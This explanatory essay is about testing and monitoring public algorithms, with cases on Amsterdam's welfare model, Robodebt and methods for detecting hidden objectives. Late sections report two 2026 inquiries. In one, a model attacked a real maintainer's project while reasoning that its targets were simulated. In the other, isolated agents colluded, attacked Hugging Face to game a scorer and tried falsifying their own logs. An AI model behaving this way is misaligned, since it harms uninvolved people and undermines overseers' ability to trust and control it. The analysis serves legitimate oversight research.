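Treating whole districts avoids some spillovers but makes the sample worth less. Households in the same district share roads, weather and bus routes, so the hundredth household tells researchers less than the first did. The design effect measures the loss:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\,r$$

Here $m$ is the number of households per area, and $r$ is the correlation between households in the same area, which is 0 if they are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are identical. Dividing the number of households by the design effect gives the number of independent households that would be equally informative. With 100 households per area and a correlation of only 0.02, the design effect is 2.98, so 3,000 households are as informative as about 1,000 independent ones.

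| Areas | Households in each | Total | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 143 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 1,007 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 2,542 |

Surveying more people in the same areas soon adds little information. With 30 areas and this correlation, the sample counts as at most 1,500 independent households, even if the city surveys everyone. The first row shows why a pilot in three offices provides so little information, however many cases they handle.

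A stepped rollout can recover some of the lost precision. The city randomly chooses the order in which its districts get the controller, for example four of its 20 districts every two months. Analysts can then compare each district with its own past and with the districts still waiting. This is often easier to defend politically, since every district eventually gets the system, and the city can stop if the first four districts have problems. Analysts have to adjust for calendar time, because more districts have the controller in the later months, which may also be rainier.

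A stepped rollout can miss slow effects. In this example, the last districts switch over after eight months, which leaves no comparison group. In the Swiss trial, employment in the two groups was almost the same throughout the first year, but after three years the share of cases with somebody in work was 5.2 percentage points higher with the software. A rollout that reached everyone within a year would probably have missed this difference.

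### A harm to a small group

Researchers usually size a trial to detect an effect on the average person, so it can easily miss harm to a minority.

Suppose a trial includes 2,000 households, half of them served by the controller. In 4% of the households, somebody walks slowly or uses a wheelchair. The controller shortens daily travel by 3 minutes for most households but lengthens it by 5 minutes for this 4%. Daily travel time varies between households with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. If we ignore clustering for simplicity, the trial has about an 85% chance of detecting the average saving but only about a 20% chance of detecting the increase for the 4%, because that group contains only 80 households.

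So the most likely report is "journeys are faster, and we found no significant harm to disabled residents". The claim about disabled residents would be true but almost worthless. Reporting a confidence interval for this small group would be more honest, because it would show that the trial could not rule out a loss of 10 minutes.

The city would need about 500 such households for an 80% chance of detecting the 5-minute loss. A random sample would have to include about 12,500 households to contain that many, so recruiting them deliberately is much cheaper. The city should also name the groups before the trial begins. If it tests 20 unaffected groups separately at the 5% level, it can expect one false alarm.

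The Colorado trial had this problem, since only 3.6% of the children, or about 170, were recorded as Black. Other things being equal, the trial could detect an effect on them as reliably as an effect on the whole sample only if it was about five times as large. Grimon and Mills found that teams with the tool investigated low-scoring Black children significantly less often, with no distinguishable increase in harm. They rightly urge caution about their findings for Black children, because with so few in the trial, a real increase in harm could easily have gone undetected.

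### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A no-consequences test and a live pilot of Smart Check, Amsterdam's experimental welfare model, produced opposite results about who was being treated unfairly. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, has the fullest account of the figures. The city ran the journalists' tests on its real data and sent back the totals. It could not reproduce all of its own earlier results exactly, so small differences between the figures mean little.

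The city began designing the model in 2019, when a scandal over childcare benefits was making Dutch officials wary of such systems. Caseworkers read every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Smart Check would take over that first screening. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and flagged any that scored above 0.56. It did not use gender or nationality. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

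The city then had to decide what "fair" meant. These are Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| All applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants needing no investigation whom the model flagged anyway | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was unfair to Dutch applicants by the second measure and to everyone else by the other three. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

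Fully equalising that measure would still have left a gap on the fourth. The figures in the table imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data needed investigating, and about 60% of the non-Dutch. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged about 26% of the Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong and 35% of the non-Dutch ones. As long as the share of applications that need investigating differs between the two groups, both measures can be equal only if the model wrongly flags no one.

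For the first bias test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

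Unusually, the city ran the same test on its caseworkers. They were also biased, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch citizens more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to everyone else. They did the reverse among cases that had not deserved it. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished, but the gap between parents and other applicants widened, and the city had not checked for that. The model also looked about 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

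The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, although the city's own pages give an April start. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications.

| Who was wrongly flagged more often? | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, no-consequences test | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost equal | Men |
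| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model had also sent more people for investigation, although it was meant to send fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers'. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project, and the city council later backed him. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

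The city's summary, on its research site openresearch.amsterdam, is more favorable to the model. It reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The pilot's design makes this disagreement hard to settle. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had nothing from the same months to compare it with. Pulitzer Center says that a human reviewed the same applications. *Researchworthiness*, the entry in the national Algorithm Register, describes an employee who checked the flagged applications, which would not be an independent second screening. Sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers alone would have given the city a proper comparison.

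"Inconclusive" is also a plausible reading of the numbers. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. With 1,600 applications, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. If the model had wrongly flagged 20% of the men and 24.4% of the women, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 29.

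### Why did the bias come back?

Nobody has established the cause, but the training data was probably part of it. More than half of the past investigations in that data had found something worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. A model trained on such data will predict too much wrongdoing. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off of 0.56 was too low for real applicants and that the city could easily have raised it. That would explain the extra investigations, but it does not directly explain why the bias changed direction.

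One possible explanation is that reweighting balances the errors only for a particular population at a particular cut-off. Suppose the model wrongly flags 10% of the honest applicants in each of two groups because they score above the cut-off. Another 20% of the honest applicants in the first group score just below it, compared with 5% in the second. If everyone's score then rises slightly, because this year's applicants have more addresses on file or fewer assets, the model will wrongly flag 30% of the honest applicants in the first group and 15% in the second.

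The people judging the flags may have changed too. The city admitted that "worth investigating" was open to interpretation, and experts re-reading a closed file may interpret the phrase differently from investigators with a live case. Some of the reversal could also be chance, because the pilot was small.

In shadow mode, the city could have looked for a change in the applicants, a badly placed cut-off and a small sample, because none of these depends on how applicants respond to the model. If the city had run the reweighted model silently on several months of new applications, it would probably have seen too many flags straight away, and the changed bias once experts had checked enough cases.

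### Should the city have run the pilot?

The city argued that the existing system was already harming people. More than half of the investigations into applications found nothing wrong, and the caseworkers who started them had biases of their own. The city hoped that the model would spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection and save €2.4 million. It had published the model's details, taken outside advice and kept people in charge of every decision. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told Pulitzer Center's reporters that the aim was to see whether the model worked, not to continue whatever the results. To its credit, the city stopped when the results were bad.

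In March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and their advocates, advised the city to stop the experiment, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The committee said about 3% of applications were fraudulent and called it disproportionate to use everyone's personal data to find them. At that rate, about 50 of the applications in the pilot would have been fraudulent, and more than 1,500 would not. The city responded by dropping some characteristics, including age, but continued the experiment. Elected councillors did not hear about the pilot until the month it was scheduled to start.

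Trials inside public services often go ahead without consent, so consent cannot always justify them. In the Swiss trial, a university ethics board waived informed consent because the trial was part of routine placement. That seems reasonable, because the refugees would have had almost no say in their canton anyway, and a random draw within the quotas was close to the usual process. An Amsterdam welfare applicant whom the model wrongly flagged, however, could face questions about her bank account and a delay to money she needed for rent, and she could hardly opt out by not applying.

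The case for exposing people to that risk depends on what the pilot could show that a safer test could not. A live pilot can show how staff act on a model's flags, but this one had no comparison group, so it was poorly designed to measure that. Its most important findings, about who was flagged and how often wrongly, could mostly have come from a second round in shadow mode, where flags have no consequences. The Participation Council would not have been entirely satisfied, because shadow mode still puts everyone's data through the model. But it would have removed the risk of needless investigations, so the pilot is hard to defend as the next step after reweighting.

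The city's argument about the caseworkers still holds. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to a process that its own test had found biased against women and Dutch citizens. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

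## What evidence separates benign from harmful optimisation?

In the invented city, a trial can show that the controller sends extra cars to the toll road and makes pedestrians in the eastern district wait longer, but not why. A harmful pattern like this has four possible explanations. It could be chance, in which case it will disappear with more data. It could be an accepted trade-off, where the people entitled to decide knew about the harm and approved it in order to reduce congestion. It could be a side effect that nobody intended or approved. Or the controller could have a hidden objective that leads it to favour the toll road.

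The longer waits and the toll-road traffic may have different explanations, so the city should test each pattern separately.

Behavioural tests are useful for ruling out chance and spotting a hidden objective, but they cannot distinguish an accepted trade-off from a side effect, because the controller does the same thing in both cases. Any evidence that somebody approved the harm will be in the council's papers.

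### Six tests

| Test | Chance | Accepted trade-off | Side effect | Hidden objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for an alternative that does nearly as well with far less harm | The harm vanishes on remeasurement | None exists, or the approvers rejected it | One often exists, but scores slightly worse on the proxy | One often exists, and may score better on the proxy |
| Stop the suspect outcome from helping the stated objective | No steady pattern | The behaviour stops | The behaviour stops | The behaviour continues |
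| Make the suspect outcome costly | No steady pattern | The system pays no more than the approval allows | The system stops paying at once | The system pays, up to the strength of its preference |
| Swap the beneficiary | No steady pattern | No change | No change | The behaviour follows the beneficiary |
| Optimise harder | No trend | Harm grows as the proxy improves, up to any approved limit | Harm grows as the proxy improves | Harm can grow after the proxy stops improving |
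| Remove signs of observation | No steady change | No change | No change | The behaviour may get worse |

Suppose engineers find a second policy that cuts average vehicle delay by 11% instead of 12%, but reduces the extra pedestrian wait from 20 seconds to 4. If the average delay was originally 50 seconds, each vehicle waits half a second longer under the second policy than under the first. For 100,000 vehicles a day with 1.5 people in each, that is about 21 person-hours. The shorter wait saves 20,000 pedestrians a day about 89 person-hours. The goal therefore didn't require most of the extra pedestrian wait, unless the council values an hour in a car at over four times an hour at the kerb.

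This is not evidence of a hidden objective, though. The first policy scored better on the proxy, so a controller with no information about pedestrians would choose it. If the second policy had cut delay by 13%, the city would have to ask why the controller chose the policy with the worse score. One benign explanation would be that its search missed the better policy.

The city could narrow the toll road to one lane in its simulator, so that sending cars there no longer serves the stated objective of reducing delay. A controller that optimises only for delay should stop favouring the toll road once its forecasts reflect the change. If the forecasts are right and it still favours the toll road, something else is influencing its choices.

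Testers can also measure how strong a preference is by slowing the toll road down one second at a time. An unbiased controller will switch to the river road as soon as the toll road becomes slower, while one with a toll bonus worth six seconds will keep choosing the toll road until it is six seconds slower. A controller that favours the toll road only to break ties will pass this test, although drivers will still pay tolls.

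Swapping the beneficiary worked moderately well for the language model that was loyal to a politician. It works less well for an accidental preference, which may be tied to a road's position on the map regardless of the owner listed in the data.

Varying how many plans the optimiser searches is probably the weakest of the six tests. The city could let it search ten timing plans, then 1,000, then a million. Pedestrians would probably wait longer as the search grew, whether their waits were an accepted trade-off or a side effect, because the proxy gives those waits no weight. It would be more suspicious if toll-road traffic kept growing after delay had stopped falling. But a crude planted rule, such as five extra seconds of green for the toll-road approach, would have much the same effect however many plans the optimiser searched.

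Removing signs of an audit can expose only a system that behaves differently when it detects one. A controller with an accidental preference usually behaves the same either way, so it will pass this test.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose the city starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the controller has a hidden objective, which is a 1% chance. Three tests then go against it. It keeps favouring the toll road when this no longer reduces delay, it accepts extra delay to do so, and it sends fewer cars there during announced audits. The likelihood ratio of a result is how many times more probable that result is with a hidden objective than without one. If the ratios for these results are 5, 8 and 3 (all invented), the odds become

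$$\frac{1}{99}\times 5\times 8\times 3=\frac{120}{99}$$

or a probability of about 55%. That would justify demanding to read the supplier's code, but hardly justify accusing the supplier of anything.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the tests are independent, both among controllers with a hidden objective and among those without one. These tests are not independent, because a controller that will accept extra delay to use the toll road will almost certainly also use it when the delay is the same either way. Once the city knows that the controller accepted extra delay, learning that it also chose the toll road at equal delay adds almost nothing. Together, the two results multiply the odds by about 8, not 40, and the final probability is about 20%.

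A single fault, such as a toll-road detector that misses queues, can also make an unbiased controller fail both tests. The city would learn more by replacing the detector, or by examining a different kind of evidence such as the code, than by running a third test with the same detector.

The calculation must also include favourable results. If the city had also swapped the roads' owners in the data and the traffic had not followed the change, that result, with a likelihood ratio of one quarter, would have lowered the original 55% to 23%. Reporting only the three failures would make the supplier look much guiltier than the full evidence does.

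The ratios are hard to know. The city could estimate them from its trial with 20 copies of the controller. If eight of the ten biased copies and one of the ten clean ones fail a test, the estimated ratio is 8. But one failure among ten clean copies is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 45%, and at 45% the ratio would be less than 2.

### Diagrams of incentives

Before running any tests, an analyst can work out which outcomes a system has an incentive to influence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with a diagram of causes and effects. One point represents the system's decision, another its score, and the rest features of the world. Arrows run from each cause to its direct effects.

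A system has what they call an instrumental control incentive on a feature $X$ if influencing $X$ is a means of changing its score. Formally, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ there is some decision $d$ such that

$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid o]\neq E_{\pi^*}[U\mid o]$$

Here $o$ is what the system observes before deciding, $U$ is its score, and $U_{X_d}$ is the score it would get if $X$ alone changed as though the system had chosen $d$. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to the score.

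Their example is a recommender that chooses posts to maximise clicks. Posts affect people's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the recommender may have an incentive to change opinions, perhaps by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. One remedy is to reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions would then not increase its reward, provided the predictions don't already include the effect of earlier posts.

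In the invented city, signal timings affect toll-road traffic, which affects average vehicle delay. A controller that only minimises delay can therefore have an incentive to fill the toll road. Timings also affect pedestrians' waits, but if those waits don't affect vehicle delay, the controller has no incentive to lengthen them, though it may do so anyway. Everitt and colleagues say their concept of an incentive leaves out side effects, even those that every optimal policy would cause. The diagram therefore helps separate a means from a by-product, but it can't rule out harm where it shows no incentive.

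The paper also defines a response incentive, which exists when every optimal policy responds to a particular feature. In its hypothetical example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, school quality affects grades, and gender affects neither. An optimal predictor will then respond to race even though race isn't one of its inputs, but it need not respond to gender, which is an input. Removing high school from the inputs removes the incentive to respond to race. DWP's fraud model may have a similar incentive to respond to nationality through other features of a claim.

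The diagrams cannot show how strong an incentive is, and they are only as good as the causal relationships somebody draws. They work less well when those relationships change over time. The 2021 results also cover only a single decision by an optimal system, and few real systems are optimal. The main limitation for finding hidden objectives is that the analyst draws the score the supplier has disclosed. If the real score includes toll income, the diagram will be missing the arrow from toll income to the score. The analysis can still show that the disclosed score gives the controller no reason for something it keeps doing, which is a good reason to look for a missing arrow.

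### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from observed behaviour instead. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. For a candidate goal $U$ and one choice among $n$ options, they model a system that pursues the goal with some degree of competence $\beta$:

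$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta E[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta E[U\mid d',s]}}$$

At $\beta=0$ the model picks option $d$ at random in situation $s$, and at high values it nearly always picks the best option. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is how much better this model predicts the real choices than random guessing does, at the value of $\beta$ that fits best:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U=\max_\beta E[\log\pi_\beta(d\mid s)]-\log\frac{1}{n}$$

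The paper's example is a mouse that can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options.

We can use the same calculation to compare two candidate goals for the city's controller. Suppose the toll plan is faster on half of all days and slower on the rest. An unbiased controller always picks the faster plan. A biased one picks the toll plan whenever it is faster and on 80% of the days when it is slower. For simplicity, assume each choice either succeeds or fails under each goal.

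| Controller and days observed | MEG towards less delay | MEG towards toll-road traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, all days | 0.69 | 0 |
| Biased, all days | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Either one, only days when the toll plan is faster | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The measure clearly separates the two controllers only if the city observes days when the two goals conflict. The city also needs a sensible mix of days, because the measure counts reliably avoiding an outcome as much as pursuing it. If the city looked only at days when the toll plan was slower, the biased controller would score 0.19 towards delay, because it would seem to be trying to increase delay. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving such scores a negative sign would fix this.

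They also prove that if a system can affect its target only through certain intermediate variables, it will score at least as high for those variables as for the target. The controller affects delay by moving traffic around, so a high score for some traffic pattern doesn't prove that it is optimising that pattern for its own sake.

In a test on a grid world of 40 squares, the measure's scores fell as the policies became more random, as they should. Scores for the true goal also fell as the task got easier, because success at an easy task is weak evidence that a policy is pursuing the goal.

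A serious weakness of the measure is that the score depends on which variables are chosen. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for a goal defined over its own actions, so that score is uninformative. A system that optimises for something nobody measures may score close to zero. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations. Computing the measure requires running other policies in the same environment. For traffic, this would need a simulator, and the computation may be impractical for large systems.

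*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems with MacDermott and colleagues' definition, argues that searching a model's internal states for goals has its own problems, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A city can accept much of this and still use the measure to compare two specific hypotheses, as in the table, but it should be much more cautious about quoting a single number for how goal-directed its controller is.

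### Why did Mythos 5 target a real person?

In two 2026 inquiries, investigators applied this sort of reasoning to real incidents. In July, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a software project whose maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated.

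If the model sincerely believed that the maintainer was not real, the incident was a mistake about the facts. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines when the model made this claim, how the claim related to its decision to attack, and whether the claim was reasonable given the information it had.

The researchers reconstructed the situation in a simulator with no internet access. Long tasks like this one rely on a written summary of earlier work, and the researchers edited that summary. They inserted up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. They then either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the situation.

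After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, yet with all 16 it continued the attack in every one of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. The clarifications tested whether Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated. If it had, removing the grounds for that belief should have stopped the attack.

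Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, a model might infer that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use one. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas honest mistakes would probably have gone both ways. Mythos 5 made these errors more often than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

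They concluded that Mythos 5 probably engages in "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusions that would let it finish its task influence how it weighs the evidence. They think its motive was to complete the assigned task, not to pursue a separate goal, but say this is hard to establish. If so, the harm was a side effect of pursuing a legitimate task too hard. One could also call the model's readiness to put the task above its limits a hidden objective, since nobody had disclosed it.

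Other models showed the same problem as Mythos 5. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted to deliver harmful code to an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Four other models did so in 1% of runs or fewer. Three of those four were newer Anthropic models, which also suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 did, so the researchers could not tell whether they had improved or had recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% figure is also hard to interpret.

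The inquiry's main weakness is that much of the evidence comes from the models' own reasoning and answers. The finding about the 16 clarifications is stronger because it rests on what the model did. The researchers also lacked information about the model's training, so their suggestion that training had rewarded convenient conclusions remains a hypothesis.

### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

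In the other inquiry, investigators could read many records but could not rerun the main model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and how about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

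The inquiry examined which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how their reasoning developed, whether they tried to conceal their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI requested the last question.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked, although an obvious theory was that they wanted to steal the answers to their test. The agents had already found a way to produce the correct answers before the attack, but they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, and stealing more answers would not have solved that problem. OpenAI had not actually set up any such check, so an investigator who considered only what the agents stood to gain would have been puzzled.

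One leading agent assigned other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and its own task. When they found none, it seemed to stop pursuing those systems. This is roughly what one would expect if the attack was a means to an end, but the agent's record ended soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

The test contributed to the cheating. According to its makers, roughly 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were inclined to help one another. Some also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

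The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long records. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the published account, though the investigators say that, apart from omissions they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

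The inquiry's scope did not include how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations to cover this, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. METR expects that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Investigators would usually have no written reasoning from a traffic controller, but they can still test an explanation of its behaviour by changing the conditions so that the explanation no longer holds. If the supplier says the controller favours the toll road because that road has spare capacity, the city can remove the spare capacity in a simulator and check whether the controller still favours it.

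### Does intent matter?

One could argue that public bodies should measure harm and fix it without trying to determine intent, because a pedestrian who misses a bus at a long red light is harmed whether or not anyone meant it. The hospital software's manufacturer, for example, greatly reduced a racial disparity without anyone having to establish whether the disparity was intended.

The argument is right about urgency, because the city can restore the old timings at the eastern crossings today, whatever caused the longer waits, and can compensate people without proving bad faith. But changing the hospital software's prediction target worked because researchers had found the cause. If the extra waits are a side effect, adding pedestrians to the proxy should reduce them. If the council accepted them as a trade-off, the remedy is to reopen the decision. If they arose by chance, a new controller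 would waste money. And if the toll-road traffic comes from a planted bonus, improving the proxy may only shift the bonus's effect to decisions that nobody is measuring.

Whether the objective was planted or accidental matters less for repairing the controller than for deciding who should repair it, since the city has to remove the preference either way. A supplier that made an honest mistake is probably the best party to correct it. If the supplier planted the bonus, someone else should make and check the repair, and the city should also check anything else it has bought from that supplier.

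So the city should protect pedestrians as quickly as the harm requires, without waiting for proof of intent. It should choose what to change based on the cause.

### Who can accept a trade-off?

Neither the supplier nor the engineer who chose the proxy can accept longer waits on the pedestrians' behalf. People can accept a burden for themselves if they understand it and can refuse it without losing something they need. Hardly anyone can refuse a city's traffic lights, so the decision falls to a body that has legal authority over the streets and answers to the people who use them. In the invented city, that body is the council.

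The council should have seen a forecast of the extra waits, who would bear them, and what the alternatives were. Councillors who voted for a 12% cut without hearing about the 11% policy did not accept the waits that the 11% policy would have avoided. If they learn about the waits later and approve them, their approval can apply to future waits but not to those in the months before.

Some of the pedestrians at the eastern crossings may be people the council does not represent, such as children or residents of the next town. The council can still make the decision, but it has less right to accept harm on their behalf, so it should consult them or those who can speak for them, and set a stricter limit on the harm they bear. A councillor with shares in the toll road should not vote.

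Amsterdam ran the Smart Check pilot against the advice of the benefit recipients on its Participation Council. An elected government may overrule the people who bear a burden, and sometimes it should, because otherwise any group could block a policy that helps many others. But it should record the objection and its reasons, and not say that those people accepted the burden.

Any approval should also set a numerical limit. If the council accepts four extra seconds of waiting at the kerb and the controller adds 20, the other 16 are an unapproved side effect.

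## What has to be watched after launch?

If the invented city's council approves four extra seconds of waiting at the kerb, it relies on evidence about one version of the controller in one year's traffic. That evidence goes out of date even if nobody changes the code.

### What changes after approval

Model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy after launch, has two main causes. One is a change in the mix of cases. If a factory closes and more people in their fifties claim benefits, a fraud model that handles that group badly will make more mistakes. The other is a change in the right answer for a given case, as when fraudsters adopt a new trick and the old warning signs become much less reliable. An office can detect a new mix of cases from the claims alone, but to detect a change in the right answers, it has to find out which claims were actually fraudulent.

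Other changes are more abrupt. A detector breaks, or a junction gets a bus lane. The supplier retrains the controller or, for a language-model agent, replaces the underlying model. New caseworkers arrive who have never decided a claim without the score. The owner's incentives can also change. The supplier's affiliate might buy the toll road two years after the audit, or a ministry might write the system's expected savings into its budget.

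### A comparison that stays in place

Once the whole city uses the controller, nobody can tell whether longer waits come from the controller or from a busier city. The city can keep a comparison group by leaving the old timings in two of its 20 districts, chosen by lottery and rotated each year, or by restoring them everywhere in one random week in ten. A benefits office can keep checking a few claims at random. People in these groups go without the improvement or face a random check, so the groups should be small. Operators should also break down results by district and population group, since a citywide average can stay flat while waits at a few crossings double.

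Without random investigations, Rotterdam might have believed that half its welfare recipients were breaking the rules. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model to rank about 30,000 recipients for investigation, and it investigated some others at random. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, its code and its training data, which the city released by mistake. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, counting honest errors, compared with about 21% of those in the random sample.

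### Adding up small changes

A slow harm is easy to miss in weekly reports, because each week looks much like the one before. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses until they are too large to put down to luck. Let $x_t$ be the measurement in week $t$, $\mu$ the approved level and $k$ an allowance, usually half the rise one wants to detect. Starting from $S_0 = 0$, the update rule is

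$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k)$$

and the chart raises an alarm when $S_t$ passes a threshold $h$.

Suppose the approved average wait at the eastern crossings is 44 seconds, weekly averages vary with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, and the city wants to catch a rise of 5 seconds. Then $k$ is 2.5. The next six weeks average 50, 47, 52, 49, 51 and 53 seconds, and the sum climbs to 3.5, 4, 9.5, 12, 16.5 and 23. With a threshold of 20, the sum triggers the alarm in the sixth week, although no single week was remarkable.

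A lower threshold gives a faster alarm and more false ones. The table assumes that weeks are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice a 5-second rise |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, threshold 15 | 2 years | 6 weeks |
| CUSUM, threshold 20 | 6 years | 8 weeks |
| CUSUM, threshold 25 | 18 years | 10 weeks |
| Any single week above 59 seconds | 14 years | 44 weeks |

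The single-week rule is worse than the last CUSUM on both measures. It is also roughly what people do when they watch a graph for a spike.

False alarms increase with the number of charts. If the city tracks 20 crossings separately with a threshold of 20, it can expect a false alarm about every 17 weeks. Raising the threshold to 25 extends that to about 47 weeks, but a real problem then takes two weeks longer to detect. That delay is tolerable if the problem is a longer wait at the kerb, but much less so if it is a wrongly stopped benefit. Snow or a rail strike can also set off the chart, so the city should plot the difference between the controller's districts and the comparison districts instead of the raw wait.

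When an alarm shows that something has changed, finding out why requires tests that can distinguish a side effect from a hidden objective.

### Three failures and their first warnings

Monitoring charts are of little use if nobody acts on them or if they track the wrong thing. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, had both problems. The government took a person's income over a longer period from tax records, divided it evenly into fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits. If the figures differed and the person could not explain why, the government demanded repayment.

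Simple arithmetic is enough to reveal the fault. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging credits her with A$500 in every fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$6,500. A tester with real payslips from a few dozen casual workers would have found such cases almost immediately. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia held that it should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials that averaging was unreliable, because many people on benefits have irregular work.

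The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the findings of the Royal Commission, a public inquiry, on the warning officials had before launch. In late 2014, in-house lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. Ministers who relied on that proposal could not have accepted the trade-off, because it was not disclosed to them.

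The budget package containing the scheme was expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the scheme itself. By the end, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A chart of debts raised would have shown the scheme performing roughly as planned.

More warnings came from 2016, when the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, began questioning the legal basis for averaging in a series of rulings, according to the then minister Shorten in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the Royal Commission's finding that the department felt free to reject the tribunal's reasoning. The department also did not appeal, and an appeal would have made the cases public. APRA's *Robodebt Royal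 Commission* (2024) notes that public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, almost three years before the scheme ended.

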